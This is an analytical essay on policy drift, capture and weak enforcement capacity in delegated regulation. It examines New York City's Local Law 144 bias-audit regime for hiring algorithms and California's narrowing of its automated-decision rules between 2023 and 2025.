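Policy drift, an idea from the political scientist Jacob Hacker, occurs when a law's text stays the same but its effects change because technology or other circumstances have changed. It can happen even when the agency follows its mandate and the government stays in power. *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel, 2012) gives the example of a US tax rule that originally encouraged investment in property. Without being amended, the rule came to let managers of private equity funds pay a lower rate of tax on their fees.

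A law on "solely" automated hiring decisions would drift if courts read "solely" literally and employers who once let software reject applicants outright began paying someone to click through its results. Fewer applicants would then have rights under the law, even though no official had decided that they should.

Hacker and his co-author Paul Pierson use the term more narrowly. In their definition, as Callander and Krehbiel quote it, policymakers must know of alternatives and fail to update the policy because an intense minority presses them not to or because somebody uses a veto. Callander and Krehbiel focus mostly on the change in a policy's effects, as does *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay*, a related model by Callander and Gregory Martin that starts from growing populations, new technologies and shifting norms. Evidence of policy drift under the broader definition must show that the number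 of decisions covered has changed while the statute, rules, guidance and enforcement have not. The narrower definition also requires proof that somebody proposed an update and somebody else stopped it. If the regulator could have updated its own guidance but preferred not to, the drift is partly bureaucratic.

Callander and Krehbiel ask how a deadlocked legislature can cope with a changing world. Their model has two periods. In the first, the outcome equals the policy. Before the second, a random shock shifts the outcome of every policy up or down by a fixed amount, with equal chances. Everyone sees the direction of the shift, so the agency has no special knowledge. A new law needs the votes of two key legislators at opposite ends of the dispute.

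In the worked example, the left legislator wants 0, the right legislator wants 2, the policy in force is 1.5 and the shift is 0.5. No new policy can pass in either period, because any move from a point between 0 and 2 hurts one of the legislators. If they keep the fixed rule, the outcome is 1.5 in the first period and either 1 or 2 in the second. An agency with full discretion would offset the shift and produce its own preferred outcome in both periods. The table adds up the squared distances over the two periods.

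| Choice | Outcome in period 1 | Outcome in period 2 | Left legislator's loss | Right legislator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule of 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 or 2 | 4.75 | 0.75 |
| Agency that wants 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.50 | 0.50 |
| Agency that wants 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.38 | 0.98 |
| Agency that wants 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 5.12 | 0.32 |

Both legislators do better with the agency that wants 1.5 than with the fixed rule, because both dislike uncertainty. They can therefore agree to delegate even though they cannot agree on a new policy. Both would accept any agency that wants between 1.39 and 1.54. The right legislator would refuse one that wants 1.3, and the left legislator would refuse one that wants 1.6.

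The legislators can't replace the agency with a promise to adjust the rule later, because neither could trust the other to keep it. If the world shifts up, the outcome becomes 2, the right legislator's favourite, so the right legislator will block the adjustment. If it shifts down, the left legislator gains and will block it instead. Once they have delegated, the same vetoes protect the agency, since neither legislator can take the power back alone. Deadlock here allows the agency to keep the outcome steady while the world moves, whereas in the veto-player example it allowed an agency to move policy away from the deal.

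Legislators may not use this remedy fully. Callander and Krehbiel show that if the median legislator, who proposes the bill, wants less than 1, this legislator will usually write limits into the delegation to pull outcomes down. The limits stop the agency from offsetting every shift, so the group loses some of the benefit. Callander and Krehbiel also find an exception to the ally principle, in which the median legislator does best with the agency that wants 1.39, the only one worth leaving unrestricted, even though agencies with closer aims are available.

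The model also assumes that the agency wants the same thing in both periods. Suppose instead that the agency wants 1.5 at first, but an election then gives it a new head who is equally likely to want 1 or 2. The second outcome is then 1 or 2, as under the fixed rule, and the whole gain from delegating disappears. So delegation is a good remedy for policy drift only if something also limits coalitional drift.

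### Capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's lasting influence turns its regulator away from the public's interest and towards the industry's. People often allege capture but rarely prove it. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a demanding standard of proof. An accuser must first give a defensible account of what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. The accuser must also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

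People who allege capture often neglect the last requirement. Many employers would prefer the agency's policy of 4 to the agreed 6, so the policy is consistent with capture, but also with an agency head's sincere belief that broad coverage would bury applicants in useless notices. Rules copied from an industry draft would suggest capture, particularly if the agency had held a different view before the lobbying began. Balla's finding that the Medicare agency listened more to doctors who expected to lose money is not enough to establish capture, since those doctors may have had better arguments.

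Industry can also influence a regulator through politicians. McNollgast describe the Public Choice school, which holds that special interests dominate agencies because either the officials or the politicians above them sell policy to the highest bidder. Another school, the New Progressives, worries about legislators who quietly intervene in an agency's daily work to help an unhappy supporter. A regulator that gives in to such requests is obeying the politicians it answers to, so closer control by legislators could make the problem worse. The New Progressives would prefer rare, visible oversight and multi-year budgets.

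If the industry got what it wanted while the legislature was drafting the law, the result may be bad policy, but it is not drift, because the regulator is carrying out what the legislature agreed to.

### Lost capacity and sub-delegation

A regulator may want to enforce a rule but lack the staff or money to do it. Suppose an employer must spend £5,000 a year to have people review a tool's scores properly, and the fine for not doing so is £1 million. If the regulator catches one offender in 100 each year, the expected fine is £10,000 a year, and an employer that cares only about money will comply. If the regulator loses most of its investigators and catches one in 1,000, the expected fine falls to £1,000, and the same employer will stop complying even though the rule has not changed.

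Politicians can often cut a budget with fewer allies than they need to change a law. McNollgast explain that a US president can use the veto to hold spending down, but not to make Congress spend more than it wants. Where a budget must be approved each year, anyone whose approval is required can block it. In the veto-player example, the first chamber could refuse to fund enforcement of a policy of 7, even though it could not lower the policy by statute.

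If Congress refuses to fund a particular rule, legislators have openly voted on that rule, so this is not drift in the strict sense. A cut to the agency's general budget can have much the same effect without such a vote.

The signs of lost capacity are fewer investigations and longer delays while the rules and the regulator's stated priorities stay the same. Slack can look similar from outside, so telling them apart requires knowing whether staff had time they did not use. The type of drift also depends on why the money ran short. If politicians who disliked the law cut the budget, the loss is a form of coalitional drift, but if the budget stayed flat while the number of hiring tools tripled, it is closer to policy drift.

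In sub-delegation, a statute or a regulator passes part of the task to another body. New York City, for example, relies on private auditors of hiring tools, and the EU relies on organisations that write technical standards. Each step creates another principal and agent, whose aims may differ. Suppose the deal is 6, and an agency that wants 5 leaves the definitions to a standards body that wants 3. The agency will step in only if the result is more than one point from what it wants, so the body chooses 4. Policy has then moved two points from the deal, one from the deal to the agency's aim and one from that aim to the body's choice, though neither gap alone would alarm anybody.

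To find out whether sub-delegation caused the drift, one can ask who wrote the text that firms follow in practice, and whether the regulator could have rejected it. If the regulator read the text, had the power to change it and was happy with it, then it was following its own preferences through somebody else. The problem is capacity if the regulator approved the text because it had nobody qualified to check it.

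### Drift from what?

Identifying drift requires knowing what the enacting legislature agreed to, but its members may not have agreed on anything precise. *A Comment on the Positive Canons Project* (Jorgensen and Shepsle, 1994) opens with a spoof dictionary entry that defines a legislature as "a body with no head and 535 bellies", a reference to the number of members of Congress.

Part of the problem is mathematical. Shepsle (1999), in *The political economy of state reform*, recounts the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that coherent individual preferences need not add up to a coherent group preference. Suppose that three legislators must choose between narrow, moderate and broad coverage:

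- The first prefers narrow, then moderate, then broad.
- The second prefers moderate, then broad, then narrow.
- The third prefers broad, then narrow, then moderate, because a moderate law would cost employers money and protect hardly anyone.

Suppose three legislators are choosing between narrow, moderate and broad coverage. A majority prefers narrow to moderate, moderate to broad, and broad to narrow, each by two votes to one. Whatever they enact, a majority would have preferred something else. If they enact moderate coverage and the regulator narrows it, two of the three will prefer the result.

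The veto-player example avoids this problem because each person in it wants coverage as close as possible to their own favourite point, unlike the third legislator here. Shepsle also points out that real groups reach decisions and stick to them. Reopening a question takes effort, and rules let people such as committee chairs and party leaders control what comes to a vote. So there is usually a deal, though whoever controlled the agenda may have had a lot of influence over it.

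Asimow raised a more practical difficulty, which is that the coalition may have made no deal on the question at hand. Jorgensen and Shepsle explain how this can happen on purpose. Suppose that one faction insists on covering only "solely" automated decisions, and another insists on covering every decision that a tool influences. They can adopt either version, compromise, put both versions into separate parts of the bill, or leave the question out. The last two options let both factions vote for the bill and gamble on what courts and regulators will do later, much as someone might prefer an even chance of $100 to a certain $50. If legislators left a gap on purpose, they intended the gap, and a court should not fill it and call the result legislative intent.

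If this is right, many complaints about drift fail. When the legislature has deliberately left the human-involvement threshold to the regulator, the regulator has done what the legislature asked whether it picks 4 or 7.

Jorgensen and Shepsle were commenting on McNollgast's earlier argument that courts can often reconstruct the deal behind a statute. McNollgast compare a statute to a contract whose parties left out some details because settling them all would have taken too long. A judge can ask what compromise the coalition would have reached, and give most weight to statements from people who would be hurt by being caught lying, such as committee chairs who need their colleagues' trust. Jorgensen and Shepsle concede that most gaps may have been left only to save time. But they note that a chair who is about to retire has less to lose by lying. It can also be hard to tell who belonged to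 the coalition, since a member may speak against a draft and later support the amended bill.

A policy can also drift from a law whose supporters never agreed on a single reading, because even a vague deal excludes some readings. Few legislators who vote for a law on automated hiring can have meant it to apply to no employer, or to every spreadsheet. A policy outside the range of plausible readings has drifted, whatever individual members had in mind. This definition leaves out smaller movements within the range, which may still affect many applicants.

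Legislators who leave a question open may not always intend the regulator to answer it. In a 1988 US Supreme Court case, Justice Brennan doubted that Congress intends agencies to define the scope of their own authority. Justice Scalia answered that questions of scope are no different from other questions of interpretation. The human-involvement threshold is a question of scope because it determines which decisions the regulator can reach. On Brennan's view, a vague definition of the threshold would not mean that legislators wanted the regulator to set it. Gersen, who sets out the dispute, adds that legislators might still prefer an agency's self-interested reading to a judge's reading or to writing a definition themselves.

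A researcher could also ignore intent and measure change from the regulator's first settled policy. This method works even if the legislature agreed on nothing, but it can miss drift that was there from the start. In the veto-player example, it would record the rise from 4 to 7 under the new head but not the earlier gap between the agreed 6 and the agency's 4.

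## New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City was the first place to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City Council passed the requirement as *Local Law 144 of 2021* on 10 November 2021. The mayor neither signed nor vetoed it, and it became law that December, the mayor's last month in office.

The law bars employers from using an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Employers must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days before using the tool, that they will use it and which characteristics it will assess. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

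The law left the detailed rules and enforcement to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, a city agency that mainly enforces consumer law. Legislatures usually delegate to agencies for their expertise, but that reason hardly applied here. The department's commissioner conceded to a Council committee that the department is not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that the outgoing administration gave it no new resources for the job (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

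### From the statute to the rule

The statute covers tools whose output employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", but it does not define "substantially". A separate sentence excludes tools like calculators and junk email filters, which do not "automate, support, substantially assist or replace" such decisions. The word "support" is weak evidence that the Council intended fairly broad coverage, though the drafters may just have been listing synonyms.

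The department published drafts of its rule in September and December 2022, held a public hearing on each, and published the final version in April 2023. It postponed enforcement twice. The second delay moved the start from 15 April to 5 July 2023 (Crowell & Moring, *New York City Delays Enforcement Date for AEDT Law*, 2023).

Under the final rule, a tool substantially assists or replaces a decision only if the employer does at least one of these things:

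- relies solely on the tool's output and considers nothing else
- uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight "than any other criterion"
- uses the output to overrule conclusions that came from other factors, including human judgement

The department said it revised the definition of covered tools after the first draft to give it "greater focus". The three conditions appear in the second draft, the department's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), and the department kept them after receiving comments on that draft. In the second draft, the department also clarified that candidates could ask for an alternative to the tool, but that the rule did not require employers to offer one.

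*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 46 comments that the department received in January 2023. Civil society organisations sent 13, software developers seven and employment law firms six, while trade unions hardly took part. Developers and hiring platforms mostly found the law too broad, and one platform wanted to replace the independent auditor with an internal team. Civil society groups often asked the department to remove the "substantially assist" condition, arguing that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. The department could not remove words that are in the statute, but it could have read them more broadly. Some of the researchers had themselves submitted comments on the civil society side.

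Other objections came from people the law would affect. The hospital group NYU Langone reports on the department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* that it received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in one year. It asks for an exemption because a ten-day wait would prolong staff shortages. Another commenter argues that a recruiter who skims a CV for ten seconds is biased too, and that nobody can audit the recruiter. This argument has some force, because a candidate who reads a tool's audit and opts for human review learns nothing about how the reviewer treats different groups.

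The department did widen the rule in one respect. The second draft covered only software that developers had refined through cross-validation or with training and testing data, so a vendor that never tested its model might have been exempt. The final rule dropped this condition, but a computer must still help choose the inputs and their weights. Groves and colleagues note that this excludes formulas whose weights people set by hand, even deliberately discriminatory ones.

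### The 1,000 applicants under both texts

In the earlier example, a tool scores 1,000 applicants, and a recruiter reads the top 50 files and invites ten people. The statute very probably applies, because it defines an employment decision as screening, and the score determines which 950 people the recruiter screens out unread.

The rule probably applies as well, because the recruiter relied solely on the score to reject the 950. The department added an example to the final rule in which an employer needs an audit despite using a tool "only to screen at an early point in the application process". That example seems to defeat the argument an employer could make that the only decision was the choice of ten people, in which experience counted for more than the score.

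The employer's better way out is to change the weights. Suppose it ranks applicants by combining the tool's score with other criteria that people assess, and the recruiter again reads only the top 50 files.

| How the employer ranks the 1,000 | Statute | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| By the score alone | Applies | Applies |
| Score 50%, written test 50% | Probably applies | Does not apply |
| Score 19%, nine other criteria 9% each | Unclear | Applies |
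| Score 10%, written test 90%, but everyone does equally well in the test | Probably applies | Does not apply |

The rule depends on whether the score has the largest weight, not on how large that weight is. A score that counts for 19% of the total can therefore fall inside the rule, while one that counts for half falls outside it because it does not outweigh the written test. Weight is also a poor measure of influence. In the last row, the score has a weight of only 10% but decides the whole order because the test does not separate the candidates.

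Two employers can therefore buy the same tool and only one will need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs one, and applicants, who cannot see the weights, have no formal way to challenge that decision.

### How a bias audit works

A bias audit compares how often a tool lets different groups through. The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, meaning the share of its applicants who move forward, and then its impact ratio:

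impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In the rule's example, 667 of 1,390 men (48.0%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47.0%) move forward. The impact ratio for women is 47.0 ÷ 48.0, or 0.979. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Asian women.

These combinations can be very small. In the same example, 7 of 17 Native American women move forward, which gives them an impact ratio of 0.789 against white men. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids meaningless numbers but also means that the smallest minorities often get no figures.

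Many tools score people without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose that 500 men and 500 women apply, and that 250 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. But if the recruiter reads only the top 50 files, and those belong to 40 men and ten women, then the recruiter has read the files of 8% of the men and 2% of the women, a ratio of 0.25. An audit that meets only the rule's minimum would not reveal this disparity.

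US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it may well be breaking federal discrimination law. The Council seems to have hoped that publishing the results would lead applicants to avoid employers with bad ones and employers to look for fairer tools.

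### The auditors

Private auditors do the testing, which makes this a case of sub-delegation. The rule disqualifies anybody who helped to build or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. Auditors need no licence. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rule largely lets them decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

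Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners who worked with the law between July 2023 and January 2024. Most auditors liked its aims but thought it ineffective, and one saw it as a first attempt that was bound to go badly. Their main practical problem was getting data. The law places the duty on employers, but the records are usually held by vendors, some of whom resisted handing them over. The guidance on sampling was so thin that, according to one auditor, someone acting in bad faith could easily pick the rows that gave excellent results.

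The auditors also described some poor practice. The rules forbid them to guess applicants' race or sex, but some still inferred it from names. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the national population is. Several auditors worked for companies they already had a relationship with, and they disagreed about whether an independent auditor may also sell advice. Some early audits were done by another department of the same company, on the theory that it was independent enough. Some auditors with published work refused to be interviewed, and they may be less careful than those who agreed.

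### Counting the audits

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes the first systematic search for the audit reports and notices that the law requires. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The study confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time.

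These numbers don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use a tool, or may have decided that its tool is outside the rule. It may also have an audit that it has hidden or not published. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law. Of the 26 firms that answered its follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or shops. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send by email.

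Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap between the two figures does not measure lawbreaking. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers and auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, which erased the record.

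Missing data can make the published ratios misleading. In an example from Gerchick and colleagues, a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, for a ratio of exactly 0.8. If the tool also rejected 20 people who did not state their sex, and all 20 were women, the true rate for women would be 40 out of 120, or 33%, and the ratio would fall to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the audited tools could fail the four-fifths rule once they allowed for missing data.

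The audits that employers publish are probably also the flattering ones. *Null Compliance* counted 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. Yet people in the audit industry told the researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Withholding a bad result can make sense for an employer, because a rejected applicant or a federal regulator can use it as evidence in court. The fines for withholding it are at most $547,500 a year (365 days at $1,500), and the employer pays nothing if the city never asks for the audit.

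The law had some effect on employers that took it seriously. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some stopped using the tools altogether, even without enforcement. One firm told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it still used them, but not for jobs in New York.

### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called the system "ineffective". The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. These concerned the quality of the audits,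 the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

Nobody has ruled on those 17, and some may turn out to be harmless. But the result looks worse because the department chose the companies from lists of published audits that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. It therefore checked employers that had at least tried to comply and left out the far larger number that had published nothing. Its staff also did not use the department's own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office, which had advised on the rule.

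The department otherwise waited for complaints, and received very few. The state auditors tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's general helpline, and trying to file complaints. Three-quarters of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. On one call, 311 advised the caller to complain to the employer.

Better call handling would help only a little, because applicants seldom know they have anything to complain about. Suppose an employer runs 1,000 people through an unaudited tool and sends no notices. If one in 20 guesses that software rejected them, and one in ten of those knows about the law and calls 311, the city gets five calls. If three-quarters of those calls are misrouted, about one reaches the enforcing agency. That caller still would not know how much weight the employer gave the score, so they could not tell whether the rule applied.

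If an employer skips the audit but sends the notices, all 1,000 people learn that it used a tool, and any of them can then look for the audit. If it skips the notices too, it violates another requirement but is less likely to draw a complaint. Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on complaints, works badly when the regulated party controls the information people need to complain.

The department could have looked for violations itself. *Null Compliance* describes it as having no power to investigate on its own initiative. But the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement, and nothing in the statute limits the department to investigating complaints.

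### What the city did next

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, since the department had hardly looked for any. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it promised to track complaints properly, consult the technology office and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It refused to study why so few people complained or to set up ways of finding violations without a complaint. It also declined to investigate fully all the potential violations that the auditors had given it.

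The department then got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes his first ten months. The mayor plans to add 71 posts to the department's staff of about 450. In September 2026 Levine announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, with an initial budget of $4 million. The department also issued a policy statement warning against algorithmic decisions that harm consumers or workers, and proposed a rule that firms cannot escape liability under consumer law by blaming their technology. Its biggest result so far is a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over delivery workers' pay. WilmerHale advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools in case the department asks about those too.

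The Council has done less. In December 2025, the same month as the Comptroller's report, it passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees. The original bill would have put the consumer department on a task force, but in testimony on the bill, Mayuga repeated that the department lacked expertise in the subject. The final version assigns the study to the city's technology department and does not mention the consumer department. It keeps Local Law 144's definition of a hiring tool unchanged and adds no duties for private employers.

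### Choice, capacity or a flawed statute

The department could have chosen a broader test. The words "substantially assist" do not require a score to outweigh every other factor, and a rule closer to ordinary English would have covered a score that counted for half. Whether the narrow test was drift is less clear, because the statute's wording is loose enough to allow it and the Council, which could have overruled the department, has not. The refusals after the Comptroller's audit are better evidence of what the department wanted, because by then it knew what it was missing.

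Some auditors blamed the law's narrow scope on lobbying by vendors and large employers, and Groves and colleagues found that vendors had pressed for narrower definitions. But "substantially assist" was already in the statute when the rulemaking began, so lobbying the department can explain only how it interpreted the phrase. The department also widened the technical definition in its final draft, which would be surprising if industry had captured it. Industry may still have influenced the Council, the department or both, but the evidence falls well short of proving it.

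Weak capacity explains part of the department's enforcement record. With no new money and no specialists, it could not have inspected thousands of employers. But it could have consulted its own workbook or called the technology office. State auditors found 17 potential problems in material where the department had found one, and much of that material was already public. This looks more like a lack of effort than a lack of resources, although staff who don't understand impact ratios may not realize they need help.

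The statute's flaws would have remained even with an energetic regulator. The Council put the duties on employers even though vendors held the data, partly because a city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. It created no public register of tools or audits. It also gave employers a reason not to publish bad ratios, since doing so invites a lawsuit and the fine for publishing nothing is modest. A broader rule would have covered more employers without changing these incentives.

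The statute is therefore probably the main reason so few audits exist, while the department's own choices better explain why it missed problems in the audits it had. The changes of 2026 may help to show how much each mattered. The department now has more staff, its own data scientists and a commissioner who likes bringing cases, but the Council has not changed the statute's definition or duties. If Levine turns to hiring tools and many employers start publishing audits, the earlier failure was mostly due to the department's lack of will and capacity. If few audits appear even though the department tries hard, the law is mainly at fault.

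## California's privacy agency and its rules on automated decisions

New York City gave its hiring law to a department with no experts in the subject and no new money for the job. California voters instead created an agency to work only on privacy, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), and guaranteed it a budget when they approved Proposition 24, *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020*, in November 2020. The measure also required the agency to regulate automated decisions but did not define them.

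### A task without a definition

Proposition 24 strengthened a 2018 state law that lets people find out what data a business holds about them, have it deleted and stop its sale. The measure lists 22 rulemaking tasks, one of which is to issue rules on "access and opt-out rights" over businesses' use of "automated decisionmaking technology, including profiling". An access right lets people ask how a business used a tool on them, and an opt-out right lets them refuse the tool. Profiling means using software to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their performance at work.

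Other items on the list give the agency more guidance. It may "further define" precise geolocation, which the measure already defines, and it must write several other rules "with the goal of maximizing consumer privacy". The item on automated decisions neither states a goal nor defines the technology, so the agency had to rely on the measure's general purposes, which are to strengthen privacy "while giving attention to the impact on business and innovation".

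Proposition 24 also set a deadline of 1 July 2022 for final rules. The agency missed it by more than three years, which gave other politicians time to take an interest in the rules.

### Who controls the agency

Voters can't hold hearings or question officials, so the measure divides supervision among politicians. The governor appoints the chair and one other member of the five-person board. The attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly (the lower house) each appoint one member. Members may serve up to eight years.

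The board is only partly independent. Like trustees, its members must "remain free from external influence" and may not take instructions from anybody. But they serve "at the pleasure of their appointing authority", as agents do, so a governor can dismiss a member over a vote that the governor had no right to direct.

The agency's funding is safer, because legislators can't easily cut it. The measure itself provides $5 million for the first year and $10 million for each later year, adjusted for the cost of living. Still, $10 million a year is not much for policing how every large business in California uses personal data.

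The legislature can amend Proposition 24 by an ordinary majority with the governor's signature, but only if the change is consistent with the measure's purposes and furthers them. According to the measure, voters restricted amendments this way because in 2019, before the earlier privacy law took effect, legislators considered bills that would have weakened it.

The restriction applies to statutes, however. It does not stop the agency from writing a narrow rule, or politicians from asking for one.

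### From "facilitate" to "replace"

The CPPA's *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2023) was a discussion draft published before formal rulemaking began. The agency opened that process with a second draft in November 2024 and issued a much narrower one in May 2025. The board adopted that version in July without further substantive changes.

| Version | Technology covered | Human-involvement threshold | Uses people could opt out of |
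|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Any system, software or process that uses personal data and computation, alone or as part of a larger system, to make, execute or facilitate a decision | The tool "facilitates" a human decision | Significant decisions; profiling of workers, job applicants and students; profiling in public places. Options for discussion: behavioural advertising, profiling of under-16s, training of tools |
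| November 2024 | Technology that uses personal data and computation to execute a decision, or to replace or facilitate a human one | The tool "substantially facilitates" a human decision | Significant decisions; "extensive profiling" at work, in education, in public or for behavioural advertising; training of tools |
| May 2025, adopted in July | Technology that uses personal data and computation to replace a human decision | The tool replaces or "substantially replaces" a human decision, meaning that no human is involved | Significant decisions only |

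The definition of "significant decision" also narrowed. The 2023 draft included insurance, criminal justice, and essential goods and services. The final list covers finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare, and it expressly excludes advertising.

The CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) explains most of these cuts as a way to "simplify implementation for businesses at this time". It says that the agency may revisit the definitions later, and that the narrower threshold responds to commenters who wanted California to match other jurisdictions.

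The agency's most noticeable deletion was the term "artificial intelligence", which no longer appears anywhere in the rules. The agency points out that the law may apply to personal data that an AI system processes whether or not a rule mentions AI, so an AI tool that rejects job applicants by itself is still covered. Firms that build AI gained the most from the changes, because the agency dropped a proposed right for people to keep their data out of the training of decision tools and removed language on deepfakes and generative models from its list of activities that require a risk assessment.

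According to Morgan Lewis' *CPPA Board Finalizes New Rules on ADMT, Cybersecurity Audits, and Risk Assessments* (2025), the agency removed the AI provisions so that the legislature could act first. If so, it deferred to the legislature that Proposition 24 was written to guard against.

Behavioural advertising, which targets people according to what they do online, was a more straightforward loss. CPPA slides on the earlier draft list it among the uses where businesses would have had no exceptions to the opt-out. Proposition 24 separately lets people stop businesses from sharing their data for advertising across different companies' sites, so the agency mainly gave up people's chance to refuse profiling within a single company's own services.

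Some less prominent cuts will make the rules harder to enforce. The agency dropped a requirement that businesses notify people after a significant decision went against them. It also dropped a requirement that businesses, when handling requests such as deletion or correction, tell people they can complain to the agency. Businesses no longer have to submit shortened versions of their risk assessments. They report how many they did and certify that they did them, and the agency must request any assessment it wants to read. The first two changes weaken oversight through complaints ("fire alarms"), and the third makes the agency's own inspections ("police patrols") more work.

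### The campaign over the drafts

Business groups had argued from early on that the agency was exceeding its powers. In a February 2025 letter, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2025) objected that the agency had turned a "narrow grant of authority" over access and opt-outs into more than 45 pages of rules on bias, explainability and model training. It asked the agency to limit opt-outs to significant decisions "made without human involvement".

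That same month, 18 of the state's 120 legislators told the agency to "redraft all" of its regulations, in a letter quoted by *CCPA Open Letter* (2025). That open letter, from an advocacy group called the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), was dated 15 April and signed by 28 organisations, many of them trade unions. Groups representing nurses, actors, screenwriters and gig workers urged the board to keep going, whereas unions had hardly taken part in New York's rulemaking. The open letter also complained that Vinhcent Le, whom it called a champion of consumer and worker protections, had lost his seat on the board in January.

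Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the board on 23 April. In the letter, quoted in KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side*, he warned of "significant unintended consequences" and "substantial costs". He said the agency could do what Proposition 24 required "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate", and that his office had been raising these concerns with agency staff for a year. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union replied that the letter repeated industry talking points and that the agency's authority was "really broad".

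The agency's supporters faced their most awkward criticism from Alastair Mactaggart, a member of its board who had co-sponsored Proposition 24. He thought the draft rules went further than the law allowed and would burden businesses too much. He also worried that industry would overwhelm the agency's small staff with lawsuits. A narrower rule may well protect more people than a broader one if the agency doesn't have the staff to defend the broader one in court.

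On 1 May, eight days after the governor's letter, the board approved the narrower text for a last round of comments. The letter can't have prompted the board to start weakening the draft, because EPIC (2025) had reported on 16 April that the board had already done so the month before. The year of private contacts before the letter may have contributed.

Jennifer Urban, who has chaired the board since it began, said in May that it had "cut to the bone", according to Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Goes DOGE on Data Regulations for AI and Algorithms*. In July, she called the rules "strong" and "reasonable".

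The agency's board adopted the regulations by five votes to none on 24 July 2025. The California Office of Administrative Law issued its *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2025) on 22 September. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. In June 2026 the agency still listed the rulemaking as complete, with no revision under way.

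### One thousand applicants in California

Under the final rules, a person is involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret and use the tool's output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. A recruiter who routinely approves the tool's recommendations without reviewing them does not qualify.

A recruiter who reads 50 files out of 1,000 probably meets the test for human involvement for those 50. Nobody looked beyond the tool's output for the other 950, so the tool seems to have rejected them without human involvement. The employer could argue that it made only one decision, which was whom to interview. But the rules, as Faegre Drinker quotes them, refer to a significant decision about "a consumer", in the singular, which suggests counting each applicant separately.

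Both earlier drafts would probably have covered all 1,000 applicants, since the score helped to decide whose file the recruiter opened. In this example, then, the agency's retreat took rights away from only 50 people. The retreat matters much more if the employer changes the process so that the recruiter reads all 1,000 files, with the score at the top of each, and nearly always follows the score. The 2023 draft would have covered every applicant, and the 2024 draft probably would have too. The final rules cover none of them, as long as the recruiter actually reviews the files and is free to disagree with the score.

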